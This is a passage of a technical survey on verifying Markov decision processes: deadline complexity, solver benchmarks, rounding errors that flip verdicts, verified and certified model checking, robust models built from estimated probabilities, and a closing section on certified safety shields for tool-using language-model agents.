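The corresponding MDP has a state for each variable, and the state for y is the target. In the state for x, one action leads to each state with probability 1/2, and the other always leads to y. The state for y always leads to x. After i rounds, each variable divided by 2^i is the highest probability, starting from its state, of being at the target after exactly i steps. For example, two rounds give x = 2 and y = 4, so the probabilities are 2/4 and 4/4.

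For the fifth step, every existing action gets a 1/3 chance of leading to a new target, and otherwise behaves as before. A new action, "gamble", reaches the new target with probability 1/2 if the system is at the old target, and never otherwise. Gambling ends the run. With at least two steps left it is a mistake, because two ordinary actions succeed with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. On the last step it is worthwhile, but only at the old target. The worst scheduler for n + 1 steps therefore tries to be at the old target after exactly n steps. If E_n is the highest probability of being there, then

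V_{n+1} = 1 − (2/3)^(n+1) + (2/3)^n · E_n/6.

### Where the extra difficulty comes from

Without a deadline, the worst scheduler can take the same action every time it visits a state, and V has only polynomially many digits. Its best action in a state can change from round to round when there is a deadline, depending on which of two values is larger in that round. These comparisons act like the "if" statements of a program, and the values' growing strings of digits act as its memory.

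The problem is much easier when a fixed memoryless scheduler makes the choices. Each round then multiplies by the same matrix, so repeated squaring reaches round n in about log n multiplications. The numbers become too long to write out, but Balaji and colleagues note that polynomial space is enough to evaluate such a chain. Repeated squaring doesn't work when each round takes a maximum over the choices. Balaji and colleagues' result also implies that the best step-dependent scheduler cannot be described as a small Markov chain, unless polynomial space is as powerful as exponential time.

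Approximate answers are easier too. If a program keeps only b binary digits of every value after each round, the errors after n rounds add up to at most n · 2^(−b), because Φ never enlarges the difference between two vectors. Choosing b slightly larger than the number of digits of n therefore gives a good approximation in polynomial space, but the program still takes n rounds. The hardness result is thus about near-ties, where the values of two actions differ only in digits far beyond those the program keeps.

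### The threshold version

Checking a safety requirement means deciding whether V_n(s₀) ≤ λ, not which action comes first. Backward induction also decides this in exponential time, but no matching lower bound follows from this work. Balaji and colleagues list the corresponding question for expected rewards as open. Their reduction doesn't settle the threshold question, because using the formula above to convert a threshold for E_n into one for V_{n+1} would produce a λ with exponentially many digits.

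The nearest results concern budgets. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) studies how hard it is to decide whether some scheduler, with probability at least τ, reaches the target with a total cost that satisfies any given combination of upper and lower limits. Each transition's cost is written in binary.

| | No open choices | Open choices |
|---|---|---|
| Model without loops | PP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
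| Model with loops | in PSPACE | EXPTIME-complete |

PP is the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time program can answer correctly with probability greater than 1/2, though possibly only slightly greater. A deadline is the special case in which every step costs 1 and the only condition is that the total cost is at most n. The upper bounds in the table therefore apply to deadlines, but the lower bounds may not.

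### Models written as programs

All these results measure the size of a model by its list of states and transitions. In practice, people usually write models as short programs. A program describing 30 components, each either working or broken, can have 2^30 states, more than a billion. Linear programming still takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that time can be exponential in the length of the program.

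*The Stochastic Arrival Problem* (2022) obtains its exponential-time upper bound for a single decision maker by unfolding a short description into as many as n · 2^n states and applying linear programming to the unfolded model. Many problems become exponentially harder when the input is a compact description, but this doesn't explain the result about deadlines. Unrolling a model over n steps produces layers with few states in each, whereas the usual proofs need exponentially wide layers to hold a computer's memory. The reduction by Balaji and colleagues stores the memory in the digits instead.

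### Which algorithm is fastest in practice?

In worst-case theory, linear programming is the better method for a checker, but most tools use value iteration. In the study that compared stopping rules, Hartmanns and colleagues also ran ten linear programming solvers to test whether the field had chosen the wrong method. Each run had four processor cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and the same 15-minute limit.

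The largest benchmark set has 366 problems from an established public collection, and two others contain 47 grid worlds and 36 models with non-trivial end components. The main comparison uses 80 problems from these sets, 35 about reachability and 45 about expected rewards. The team kept only problems on which at least one algorithm took more than 5 seconds and at least one finished within 120 seconds. A separate set of 200 numerically difficult problems comes from software that monitors a system while it runs.

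The table shows how many of the 80 problems some of the methods solved correctly, before the optimisations described below.

| Method | Arithmetic | Solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration with the naive stopping test (Storm) | floating-point | 74 |
| Linear programming, Gurobi (Storm) | floating-point | 47 |
| Linear programming, COPT | floating-point | 44 |
| Linear programming, HiGHS | floating-point | 38 |
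| Linear programming, GLPK | floating-point | 7 |
| Policy iteration | exact | 27 |
| Value iteration with rounding to fractions | exact | 25 |
| Linear programming, SoPlex | exact | 10 |
| Linear programming, Z3 | exact | 1 |

The choice of solver made a large difference. The team used two commercial solvers, Gurobi and COPT, under academic licences, and HiGHS was the fastest open-source solver. Gurobi's simplex method, which can take exponential time, solved 47 problems, while its barrier method, which is guaranteed to run in polynomial time, solved 42.

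Two optimisations helped both linear programming and policy iteration. One splits the model into strongly connected components and solves them one at a time, starting with those closest to the end of a run. With it, exact policy iteration solved as many as 50 problems, up from 27. The other runs value iteration briefly to get a good initial scheduler for policy iteration, or bounds on the variables of the linear program.

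Even with such tuning, linear programming was almost always slower than the methods with exponential worst cases. Optimistic value iteration, which the paper recommends as a default, and policy iteration with a good initial scheduler both did well across the broad benchmark sets. On the 200 monitoring problems, however, value iteration was clearly worse than policy iteration or linear programming. The models in these problems often send the system back to its starting state, as the two-branch model does.

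The selection of problems limits how far these rankings generalise. Every model had to fit in memory, and requiring a solution within 120 seconds removed problems that were hard for all the methods tried. Implementation details also affect performance. Storing the states in random order made value iteration two to eight times slower, and policy iteration then solved nine fewer problems. The team repeated part of the study on nine machines and found the same overall trends, but the relative speed of two algorithms on a single problem could change noticeably with the hardware.

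No single algorithm performed nearly as well as picking the best one for each problem. For a model that takes too long to check, Hartmanns and colleagues suggest trying two configurations of value iteration, one of interval iteration and one of policy iteration.

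## How can a computed verdict be wrong, and how can it be certified?

On paper, linear programming and policy iteration compute V exactly, and interval iteration encloses it between two bounds. A program based on these methods can still print a wrong number, and if that number falls on the wrong side of λ, the verdict is wrong too. Chatterjee and colleagues list four sources of error in model checkers:

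- unsound algorithms and shortcuts, such as the naive stopping test for value iteration,
- rounding in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only about 16 significant decimal digits of each number,
- errors in external software, such as commercial linear programming solvers,
- ordinary programming mistakes.

Errors that produce a plausible number are more dangerous than errors that are easy to notice. As an example of the second kind, Kohlen and colleagues report that interval iteration for expected rewards in the model checker mcsta never converges on some inputs.

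### A small model that defeats the solvers

Hartmanns and colleagues constructed a family of models M_n on which every floating-point method they tested fails once n is large enough. M_n is the two-branch system of Haddad and Monmege with n steps in each branch and two actions in every state along the branches. "Move" advances one step or returns to the start, each with probability 1/2. "Jump" ends the run immediately, in the target or the dead end, each with probability 1/2.

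To maximise the probability of reaching the target, the scheduler should jump only in the last state before the dead end. Let q be the probability that an attempt from the start reaches the last state before the target. By symmetry, the attempt reaches the last state before the dead end with the same probability. In the state before the target, moving wins with probability 1/2 and otherwise starts a new attempt. In the state before the dead end, jumping wins or loses with probability 1/2 each. An attempt therefore wins with probability q/2 + q/2 = q and loses with probability q/2, so the maximum is 2/3 for every n. The same argument with the branches exchanged gives a minimum of 1/3.

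M_20 has 41 states, but q is 2^(−19), or about two in a million. Value iteration with the naive stopping test returned 0.247 for the minimum and 0.500 for the maximum. The table shows the model size up to which the methods that are exact in theory gave correct results with their default settings. A result counts as correct if it is within 0.01 of the true value.

| Method | Largest n with correct results |
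|---|---|
| Linear programming: COPT, CPLEX, Gurobi | 18 |
| Policy iteration in Storm | 20 |
| Linear programming: HiGHS, Mosek | 22 |
| Linear programming: GLPK | 24 |
| Linear programming: Glop | 25 |
| Linear programming: lp_solve | 28 |
| Linear programming: SoPlex | 34 |

Beyond these limits, most of the methods return about 1/2 for both values. GLPK and Glop at first get only the maximum wrong, but GLPK also gets the minimum wrong from n = 52 and Glop from n = 29. The reliable variants of value iteration give correct bounds but take too long as n grows. For very large n, they can't converge in floating-point arithmetic, because each round would change the values by less than the number format can represent.

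### What a solver's tolerance hides

A floating-point solver accepts a solution that violates the constraints slightly, as long as each violation is below a feasibility tolerance. Hartmanns and colleagues varied this setting, together with a similar one for optimality, and got the same limits for Gurobi and HiGHS:

| Tolerance | 10^−4 | 10^−5 | 10^−6 | 10^−7 | 10^−8 | 10^−9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
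| Largest n with correct results | 12 | 15 | 18 | 22 | 25 | 28 |

The two solvers differ in the earlier table only because Gurobi's default is 10^−6 and HiGHS's is 10^−7.

A short calculation explains these limits. Suppose that in the linear program for the maximum, the start and every state on the losing branch have the value 1/2, and the state k steps before the target has the value 1/2 + 2^(−(k+1)). The start's value is then wrong by 1/6. All constraints hold except the one for the start, which requires a value of at least 1/2 + 2^(−(n+1)), so the violation is only 2^(−(n+1)). For n = 18 the violation is about 1.9 · 10^−6, which a solver with tolerance 10^−6 rejects. For n = 19 it is about 0.95 · 10^−6, and the solver can accept the wrong answer. The same comparison gives the correct limit for the other five tolerances.

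A smaller tolerance helps on any one model, but no single tolerance is small enough for all models. On the 80 benchmark problems, Gurobi gave 9 wrong results with a tolerance of 10^−3, one with 10^−6 and none with 10^−9. HiGHS gave none with 10^−6 but two with 10^−7. With 10^−9, Gurobi ran out of time on 16 problems and HiGHS on 22, so the absence of errors at that tolerance covers only the problems they finished.

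### Policy iteration with an approximate solver

Each round of policy iteration solves a system of linear equations, and many tools solve it only approximately to save time. Hartmanns and colleagues prove that the final answer can be off by more than ε even when each solution is within ε of the truth.

In their counterexample, state s₀ has two actions. Action a leads to a state from which the system reaches the target with probability 0.1. Action b leads to state s₂, from which the system moves to the target with probability δ/2, to a dead end with probability δ/2, and back to s₀ with probability 1 − δ. Always choosing b reaches the target with probability 0.5, so b is the better action.

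Suppose policy iteration starts with a. The exact value of s₀ is then 0.1, and that of s₂ is

δ/2 + (1 − δ) · 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.4δ.

This is above 0.1, so an exact program would switch to b. But a solver with precision ε may return 0.1 + ε for s₀ and for the state that a leads to. If 0.4δ < ε, action a looks better than b, and policy iteration stops. The final scheduler reaches the target with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, however small ε is. The reported value, 0.1 + ε, is too low by 0.4 − ε, which is more than ε when ε < 0.2.

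One fix is to compute lower and upper bounds for each action, and to choose an action only when its lower bound exceeds every other action's upper bound. Another is to solve the equations exactly. Several of Storm's approximate solvers led to between 3 and 10 wrong results on the 80 benchmark problems.

### When the verdict flips

Suppose the target of M_20 is a bad state and the safety threshold is λ = 0.6. The worst-case probability of reaching the target is 2/3, so the system violates the requirement. A checker that uses HiGHS with default settings reports this correctly. A checker that uses Gurobi gets 0.5 and wrongly reports that the same 41-state model is safe, as does naive value iteration. The same happens for any threshold clearly between 0.5 and 2/3.

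Apart from rounding, value iteration from below can err only by returning values that are too low. When used to check an upper limit on failure probability, it may therefore miss a violation but can't raise a false alarm. Linear programming can err in either direction. On M_20, Gurobi returns a minimum of 1/2, but the true minimum is 1/3. A designer relying on this result would wrongly conclude that no scheduler keeps the failure probability at or below 0.4.

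### Proving the program correct

Kohlen and colleagues removed several of these sources of error by proving an implementation of interval iteration correct. They used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a person supplies the main steps of a proof and a small trusted kernel checks every inference. A bug outside the kernel therefore can't make Isabelle accept a false theorem.

Kohlen and colleagues start with a mathematical description of interval iteration over the real numbers and prove that its two sequences enclose the true value and converge to it. They then replace the description step by step with more concrete programs, and prove each time that the new program still meets the specification. Sets of states become arrays, and real numbers become floating-point numbers. The last program is in LLVM, a low-level language that compilers turn into machine code.

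Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to the nearest available number, which can push a lower bound above the true value. Modern processors can also round every result down or every result up. The verified program rounds down when computing lower bounds and up when computing upper bounds.

The running example shows the effect if we keep only two decimal places. The recurrence for "running" then gives

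- 0.50, 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62, 0.63, 0.64, 0.64, … for the lower bound,
- 0.90, 0.83, 0.79, 0.76, 0.74, 0.72, 0.71, 0.70, 0.69, 0.69, … for the upper bound.

Both sequences get stuck, but V(running) = 2/3 still lies between them. The bounds confirm λ = 0.7 and refute λ = 0.6 but leave λ = 0.65 undecided. With 16 digits instead of two, the remaining gap is usually far too small to matter.

Each operation in the program needs its own proof that it preserves bounds:

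- **Multiplication and addition.** All numbers must be non-negative. Otherwise −2 would be a lower bound for 1, but (−2) · (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1 · 1.
- **Minimum and maximum.** The program may pick the wrong action without spoiling the bound. If 4 is a lower bound for 5, and 3 is a lower bound for 6, then the smaller bound, 3, belongs to the larger number. It is still a lower bound for the minimum, 5.
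- **Comparison.** If an upper bound for one number is at most a lower bound for another, the first number is certainly at most the second. If not, the comparison settles nothing.

The final theorem covers the LLVM program itself. If the input is a well-formed model whose end components have already been collapsed, and its number of states fits the 64-bit format, then the program returns valid lower and upper bounds for every state. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the bounds are close together, because the convergence proof needs real numbers. A program that always returned 0 as the lower bound and 1 as the upper bound would also satisfy it. However, the user can see from the gap between the bounds how precise the result is.

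Earlier verified programs for MDPs used exact arithmetic and were much slower than ordinary tools. To test whether the new program avoids this slowdown, Kohlen and colleagues built it into mcsta and ran it on 49 benchmark problems with between one million and 100 million states. It was about as fast as two unverified implementations, one with ordinary and one with directed rounding. On every problem, it brought the gap below 10^−6 in under ten minutes. It used about 20% more memory than the unverified implementation with ordinary rounding.

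Other parts of mcsta remain unverified, including the code that reads the model and the code that collapses maximal end components. Kohlen and colleagues prove the mathematics of collapsing but not an efficient program for it. The code that finds these components already had its own proof. A small piece of unverified code also converts each probability from a fraction of 64-bit integers into two floating-point bounds. This step needs care because integers above 2^53 may not fit exactly into the floating-point format.

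### Certificates for upper bounds

The alternative is to leave the model checker unverified and check each of its answers. The model checker must then return a certificate, which is data that a simple independent program can use to confirm the claimed bound.

Chatterjee and colleagues certify an upper bound on V with a vector x that has entries in [0, 1] and satisfies Φ(x) ≤ x. The induction rule then gives V ≤ x, so the system is safe if x(s₀) ≤ λ.

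The check takes one pass over the transitions. It works however the model checker found x, even if the model has end components. It must use exact fractions to detect small violations. The wrong solution for M_20 violates its constraint by only 2^(−21), which a floating-point solver may ignore.

An exact check can also reject an answer that is only slightly rounded. For the machine, the true value of "running" is 2/3, and the nearest standard floating-point number is just below that. Every x that passes the check is an upper bound on the true values, so no valid certificate can use this number for "running". Rounding up instead gives a valid certificate.

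### Why a lower bound needs a distance

A certificate that a system is unsafe has to prove a lower bound on V above λ. The condition x ≤ Φ(x) isn't enough, since x(running) = 0.9 satisfies it in the machine with the extra action "idle". The certificate must also show that the claimed probability comes from paths that reach B.

Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a function r that gives each state a whole number or ∞. The number is an upper bound on the state's distance to B along suitable actions. The checker tests three conditions for every state s outside B:

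1. x(s) ≤ Φ(x)(s).
2. If r(s) is finite, some action a with Σ_t δ(s, a, t) · x(t) ≥ x(s) can lead to a state t with r(t) ≤ r(s) − 1.
3. If x(s) > 0, then r(s) is finite.

For the machine with "idle", let x = 0.66 and r = 1 for "running", x = 1 and r = 0 for "failed", and x = 0 and r = ∞ for "stopped". Under "continue", the average of x over the next state is 0.2 + 0.7 · 0.66 = 0.662, which is at least 0.66, and "continue" can lead directly to "failed". All three conditions hold, so V(running) ≥ 0.66, and the machine fails the safety threshold λ = 0.65.

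With x(running) = 0.9, "continue" has an average of only 0.83, so condition 2 allows only "idle", which leads back to "running". Then r(running) would have to be at most r(running) − 1. No finite number satisfies this, so the checker rejects the claim.

The conditions suffice because they yield a scheduler that reaches B from s with probability at least x(s). This scheduler plays the action from condition 2 wherever r is finite. Its choices never lower the average of x, and each has a positive chance of bringing the system closer to B, so the bound follows from the progress argument for memoryless schedulers. The certificate is enough to reconstruct the scheduler.

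A lower bound on the minimum probability of reaching B must hold for every scheduler, so it requires a stricter distance function r. Every action, not just one, must be able to lead to a state with a smaller r.

### Farkas certificates

In *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019) derive an earlier kind of certificate from Farkas' lemma, a theorem on when a system of linear inequalities has a solution. Their certificate for an upper bound on V is again a vector that satisfies the constraints of the linear program. Their certificate for a lower bound has one non-negative number for each state-action pair. As in the dual linear program, we can read this number as the expected number of times a scheduler takes that action in that state.

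For the original machine, 3.3 for "continue" and 0 for "rush" is such a certificate. Since V(running) ≥ 0.2 + 0.7 · V(running), multiplying by 3.3 and rearranging gives

0.99 · V(running) ≥ 0.66, and hence V(running) ≥ 0.66.

The weights combine inequalities that V is known to satisfy into the desired bound, so this proof requires no distance function.

Funke and colleagues assume that under every scheduler the run ends in the target or the dead end with probability 1. In other models, a program must first collapse the end components, and a mistake there would invalidate the proof. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* addresses this risk with a separate certificate for the maximal end components, and provides the first implementation of such a certificate. Fixed-point certificates are more compact because they need at most one distance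 function to handle end components.

### Producing and checking certificates

Exact policy iteration yields a certificate almost for free, because V satisfies both Φ(V) ≤ V and V ≤ Φ(V). A graph search that starts from B supplies the distances. Interval iteration should also work, since its lower and upper values satisfy the required inequalities in exact arithmetic, but rounding often breaks them. Chatterjee and colleagues tried two remedies in Storm. One is directed rounding. The other is smoothing, which replaces Φ by

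Φ_γ(x) = γ · x + (1 − γ) · Φ(x), with γ between 0 and 1.

A vector satisfies Φ_γ(x) ≤ x exactly when it satisfies Φ(x) ≤ x, and the same holds for the reverse inequality. The smoothed values eventually rise or fall strictly in each round, which leaves some room for rounding errors. However, smoothing slows convergence. In the running example, the distance to 2/3 is multiplied each round by 0.7 without smoothing, by 0.715 with γ = 0.05, and by 0.97 with γ = 0.9.

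The best variant of interval iteration in the experiments combined directed rounding with γ = 0.05. With a limit of 15 minutes each, this variant or exact policy iteration produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Each certificate contained upper and lower bounds for every state, with a relative gap of at most 10^−6. For some problems, only one of the two methods produced a certificate.

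Producing a certificate took at most about twice as long as an ordinary run for exact policy iteration, and typically 1.5 to 4 times as long for interval iteration. Certification usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, and usually timed out for models with more than 10 million.

Storm can check its own certificates or export them to an independent checker that Chatterjee and colleagues proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. The checker uses exact fractions and usually finishes within 30 seconds on models with up to about a million states, with much of that time spent reading the files. With exact policy iteration, producing and checking certificates roughly doubled the total time on the problems that still finished, while a few others ran out of time or memory. The checks also exposed mistakes in Storm's new code during development.

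### Comparison with exact arithmetic

A third option is to run an ordinary, unverified algorithm with exact fractions. Storm's exact methods solve M_n correctly, though they take longer. Exact policy iteration solved more of the 80 benchmark problems than some versions with approximate equation solvers, possibly because rounding errors make those versions change schedulers needlessly.

| | Exact fractions | Verified interval iteration | Checked certificates |
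|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding errors | none | can only widen the bounds | the checker rejects bounds they invalidate |
| Mistakes in the solver's code | can go unnoticed | ruled out by proof | the checker rejects wrong bounds |
| Result | exact value | two bounds | two bounds, or the exact value |
| Main cost | slow on many models | work on a new proof whenever the algorithm changes | extra time for each answer |

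Exact arithmetic prevents only rounding errors, so a programming mistake can still produce a precise but wrong fraction. For thresholds very close to V, the best choice is exact policy iteration with a checked certificate. Unlike bounds that only approach 2/3, it can prove that V(running) ≤ 2/3 for the machine. For large models with thresholds further from V, verified interval iteration is attractive because it takes hardly any extra time.

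Kohlen and colleagues note that certificates let developers improve a solver without redoing a proof. They add that the certificate checker has to read the entire model and the bounds for all states, which may limit its speed.

None of these methods checks whether the list of states and transitions is correct. Tools usually build this list from a short program, using code that neither project verified. Suppose a faulty translator records the machine's risk of failure under "continue" as 0.02 instead of 0.2 and assigns the difference to "stopped". The vector with 0.5 for "running" is then a valid certificate, because "rush" gives 0.5 and "continue" gives 0.02 + 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.37. A perfect checker would confirm that the mistranslated machine meets the threshold λ = 0.6, but the real machine fails with probability up to 2/3.

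## What does a verdict mean when the transition probabilities are estimated?

Engineers often have to estimate transition probabilities from a limited number of observations. Suppose they know only that "continue" makes the machine fail with some probability q between 0.15 and 0.25. As before, it leaves the machine running with probability 0.7 and otherwise stops it safely. "Always continue" then fails with probability q/0.3 and "always rush" with probability 0.5, so

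V(running) = max(0.5, q/0.3).

The worst-case reachability probability lies between 1/2 and 5/6. If q is 0.25 instead of 0.2, this probability rises by 1/6, which is more than three times the error in q. The increase is larger than the error because a scheduler that always continues takes the same risk 10/3 times on average.

A much smaller error can reverse a verdict. With λ = 0.7, the estimate q = 0.2 gives a verdict of safe, but if q is really 0.22, the worst-case probability is 0.73. A certificate doesn't protect against this error, because it proves a bound only for the estimated model.

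Systems that run for longer are more sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities. The slow state on which the naive stopping test failed has value 0.5, because it moves to a bad state and to a safe end with probability 5 · 10^−7 each. If the true probabilities are 7.5 · 10^−7 and 2.5 · 10^−7, its value is 0.75.

### Possible and impossible transitions

Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proves that small errors have small effects if the model has the right set of possible transitions. The theorem covers two-player games, which include MDPs as a special case. If no transition probability is wrong by more than d, the value is wrong by at most

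(1 + d/η)^(2N) − 1,

where η is the smallest positive transition probability and N the number of states. This tends to 0 with d, but it can be very loose. If q is 0.21 instead of 0.2, then d = 0.01 and η = 0.09, and the bound is 0.88. The actual change is 0.03.

If a transition that the model treats as impossible can happen, there is no such bound. In the machine with the extra action "idle", if idling causes a failure with probability 10^−9 each time, a scheduler that idles forever fails with certainty, so V(running) jumps from 2/3 to 1. *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which every impossible transition gets a tiny positive probability and every scheduler then reaches the target with probability 1.

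A deadline limits the damage. Within a million steps, the new transition can raise the failure probability by at most 0.001.

No finite amount of data can rule out a sufficiently rare transition. Guarantees without a deadline therefore need an extra assumption, as Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. The modeller must know either which successors each action can have or a minimum p_min for all positive transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that once the proven lower bounds for the observed successors add up to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, so there can be no unobserved successor.

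### The robust recurrence

A robust MDP has a set C(s, a) of possible distributions for each action, in place of a single one. The robust version of the exact recurrence takes the maximum over these distributions as well as over the actions:

W_n(s) = max over actions a of max over p in C(s, a) of Σ_t p(t) · W_{n−1}(t).

W_n equals V_n at n = 0 and in bad states. If every set contains the true distribution, then V_n ≤ W_n for every n, by induction, because the maximum average over a set is at least the average under the true distribution.

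*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) presents such models as a game in which an agent chooses actions and "nature" chooses the distributions. Nature usually works against the agent, but in a worst-case analysis the scheduler and nature both try to cause a failure, so they act as one player. If each set of distributions has finitely many corners, as the sets below do, we can replace each action with one action per corner and get an ordinary finite MDP. The limit theorem, the induction rule and the result on memoryless schedulers therefore still apply.

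A designer who wants to prevent failures faces a game, with a minimum over actions and a maximum over distributions. Suilen and colleagues note that the natural counterpart of the linear program is no longer convex for this game.

The recurrence selects transition probabilities separately for each state and action. If a single unknown quantity, such as the temperature, affects several actions, the calculation may combine values that can't occur together. The result is still an upper bound, but a looser one. Keeping track of such links can take a lot of computation. For discounted rewards, Suilen and colleagues cite a result that evaluating even one given policy can be NP-hard when the links are included.

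Replacing the inner maximum with a minimum gives a lower bound on V_n. A threshold check on estimated data can therefore prove safety, prove a violation, or be inconclusive. For the machine without a deadline, the check proves safety if λ is at least 5/6, proves a violation if λ is below 1/2, and is inconclusive otherwise. Without a deadline, the program can use the two-sided stopping rule, which *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* extends to robust values.

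### Moving probability to the riskiest successors

Finding the inner maximum takes little more than sorting. Suppose the data give an interval for each transition:

| Next state after "continue" | Interval | Worst distribution |
|---|---|---|
| failed | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.25 |
| running | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.70 |
| stopped | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 |

Each successor first gets its lower end. These add up to 0.85, which leaves 0.15 to distribute, beginning with the successor of highest value. "Failed" gets 0.10, which brings it to its upper end, "running" gets the remaining 0.05, and "stopped" gets nothing more. The worst case is again 0.25/0.3 = 5/6.

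The other common choice puts one error margin on the whole distribution. The set then contains every distribution within L1 distance β of the estimate, where the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Moving probability from one successor to another counts twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so at most β/2 can move. The worst choice takes it from the successors with the lowest values and gives it to the one with the highest. With the estimate (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and β = 0.1, this moves 0.05 from "stopped" to "failed" and again gives 5/6.

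With β = 0.2, all of the probability of "stopped" can move to other outcomes. The machine then has no safe way out under "continue", and the bound without a deadline is 1.

### How much data a verdict takes

The radius β depends on the number of observations. One formula, which follows from an inequality by Weissman and colleagues, is

β = √( (2/n₀) · ln((2^k − 2) · R/α) ).

Here n₀ is the number of times the action was observed in that state, k the number of possible successors, and R the number of state–action pairs with random outcomes. With probability at least 1 − α, all R sets contain their true distributions.

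For the machine, "rush" and "continue" have random outcomes, so R = 2, and "continue" has k = 3. Let α = 0.05, and suppose the estimates happen to be exactly right. About 1,100 observations of "continue" give β = 0.1 and certify a worst case of 5/6. To certify λ = 0.7, at most 0.01 of probability may move to "failed", so β can't exceed 0.02, which takes about 27,400 observations.

For rare failures, the upper bound on the failure probability depends heavily on the type of set. Suppose an action either succeeds or fails, and 1,000 trials produced no failures. With α = 0.05 and no other actions to estimate, the L1 set includes failure probabilities up to 0.043. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, is calculated from the exact distribution of the failure count and includes probabilities only up to 0.0037.

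The confidence 1 − α refers to the random draw of the data. If the data are misleading, the bound may be wrong for every run that relies on it. Before anyone collects data, the probability that a later run fails is therefore only guaranteed to be at most α + (1 − α)λ. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, that is 0.145. If λ is small, α should be small too. A smaller α requires relatively little extra data, because α appears only inside the logarithm. Reducing it from 0.05 to one in a million would take about three times as many observations of "continue" for the same radius.

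### Longer deadlines

The gap between W_n and V_n can grow with every step. If the true distribution and the one nature picks are both within β of the estimate, changing one into the other moves at most β of probability. Since values lie between 0 and 1, each step adds at most β to the error, so W_n ≤ V_n + nβ. Because β shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations, a deadline ten times as long may need a hundred times as much data for the same accuracy.

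For the machine with β = 0.1 for "continue", and with "rush" known exactly, the actual gap is smaller:

| Steps n | V_n(running) with q = 0.2 | Robust bound W_n(running) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.627 | 0.753 | 0.127 |
| 10 | 0.660 | 0.820 | 0.160 |
| no deadline | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.167 |

The gap levels off because most runs end after a few steps.

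### A bound for every controller of an AI agent

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) apply the step-bounded robust recurrence to agents built on language models. Each agent repeatedly chooses a tool call, such as reading or deleting a file, and receives the result. The language model is the scheduler, and its choices may depend on the whole transcript. The agent's operator may replace the model within months.

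The transcript can grow without limit, so an engineer summarises it by a few yes-or-no facts, for example whether the agent has permission to write files. Each combination of answers is one state of a finite MDP. A shield lists the calls that the agent may make in each state. Baheri and Wei make four assumptions:

- The next state depends only on the current state and the call, and not on the rest of the transcript or the time.
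- Harm is irreversible, so bad states are absorbing.
- The agent can always halt, which hands control to a person and ends the run safely.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever controller makes the call.

They also assume that the engineer knows which states each call can lead to, though not how likely they are.

The data come from logs of earlier runs, and how often a call appears in them may depend on how earlier calls turned out, so a formula for a fixed sample size does not directly apply. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number n₀ for each state and call before looking at the data, and use only the first n₀ observations. If there are fewer than n₀, the set contains every distribution over the possible successors, so the bound remains valid but may be too loose to be useful.

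They prove that, with probability at least 1 − α over the logs, every controller that respects the shield reaches a bad state within n steps with probability at most W_n. This holds for every starting state and every n up to the chosen deadline, including for controllers that randomise or use the full transcript. The proof combines the argument that no scheduler can exceed the value computed by backward induction with the inequality V_n ≤ W_n. An operator can replace the language model without recalculating the bound, as long as the environment, the tools and the definition of harm stay the same.

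The engineer may use the same logs to choose the shield and to certify it. The choice of shield does not affect whether the sets contain the true distributions, so if they do, the bounds hold for all shields at once. The paper's algorithm starts by allowing everything, then forbids one call in one state at a time until W_n is low enough. In the worst case, it ends with a shield that allows only halting, for which the bound is 0.

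### The grid experiment

Baheri and Wei compared the bound with the true risk on a 7 × 7 grid with known transition probabilities. The nine cells in the middle are bad, and the agent has to cross from one corner to the opposite one. Each move slips with probability 0.16. The deadline is 16 steps, the threshold is 0.10, and α is 0.05. Without a shield, the worst controller reaches a bad cell with probability close to 1.

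The algorithm used 12,000 logged episodes to build a shield with a certified risk of 0.072. The true worst-case risk with this shield is 0.009. The researchers ran the worst permitted controller 40,000 times, and it reached a bad cell in 1.0% of the runs.

The bound is thus about eight times the true risk. More data would tighten it. For the same shield, the certified risk falls from 0.189 with 3,000 episodes to 0.023 with 120,000. Because the method discards surplus observations, the shield forbids 50.5% of the available state–action pairs, compared with 25.5% if the method could use all the data.

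Success with one dataset is weak evidence for a claim about random datasets, so they drew 100 datasets at each of two sizes and built a new shield from every dataset.

| Logged episodes | True risk within the certified bound | Average certified risk | Average true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100 of 100 | 0.076 | 0.002 |
| 12,000 | 100 of 100 | 0.074 | 0.008 |

The true risk also stayed below the threshold every time. This risk is higher with more data because narrower sets allow less restrictive shields. A method that failed on 5% of datasets would pass 100 in a row only 0.6% of the time, so the method is probably more cautious here than its stated confidence requires. But the grid satisfies all four assumptions by construction, so this experiment checks only the statistics.

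### Testing the Markov assumption

For a real agent, the first assumption, called the Markov assumption, is the most doubtful. It fails if the facts chosen to describe the state leave out something important. Suppose the state "running" does not record whether the machine is hot. Under "continue", a cool machine fails with probability 0.1 and a hot one with probability 0.3, and both keep running with probability 0.7. If half of the logged attempts were on hot machines, the estimated failure probability approaches 0.2 as the data grow, and the confidence set shrinks around that value even though it is wrong for both kinds of machine. A hot machine that stays hot and always continues eventually fails with probability 1.

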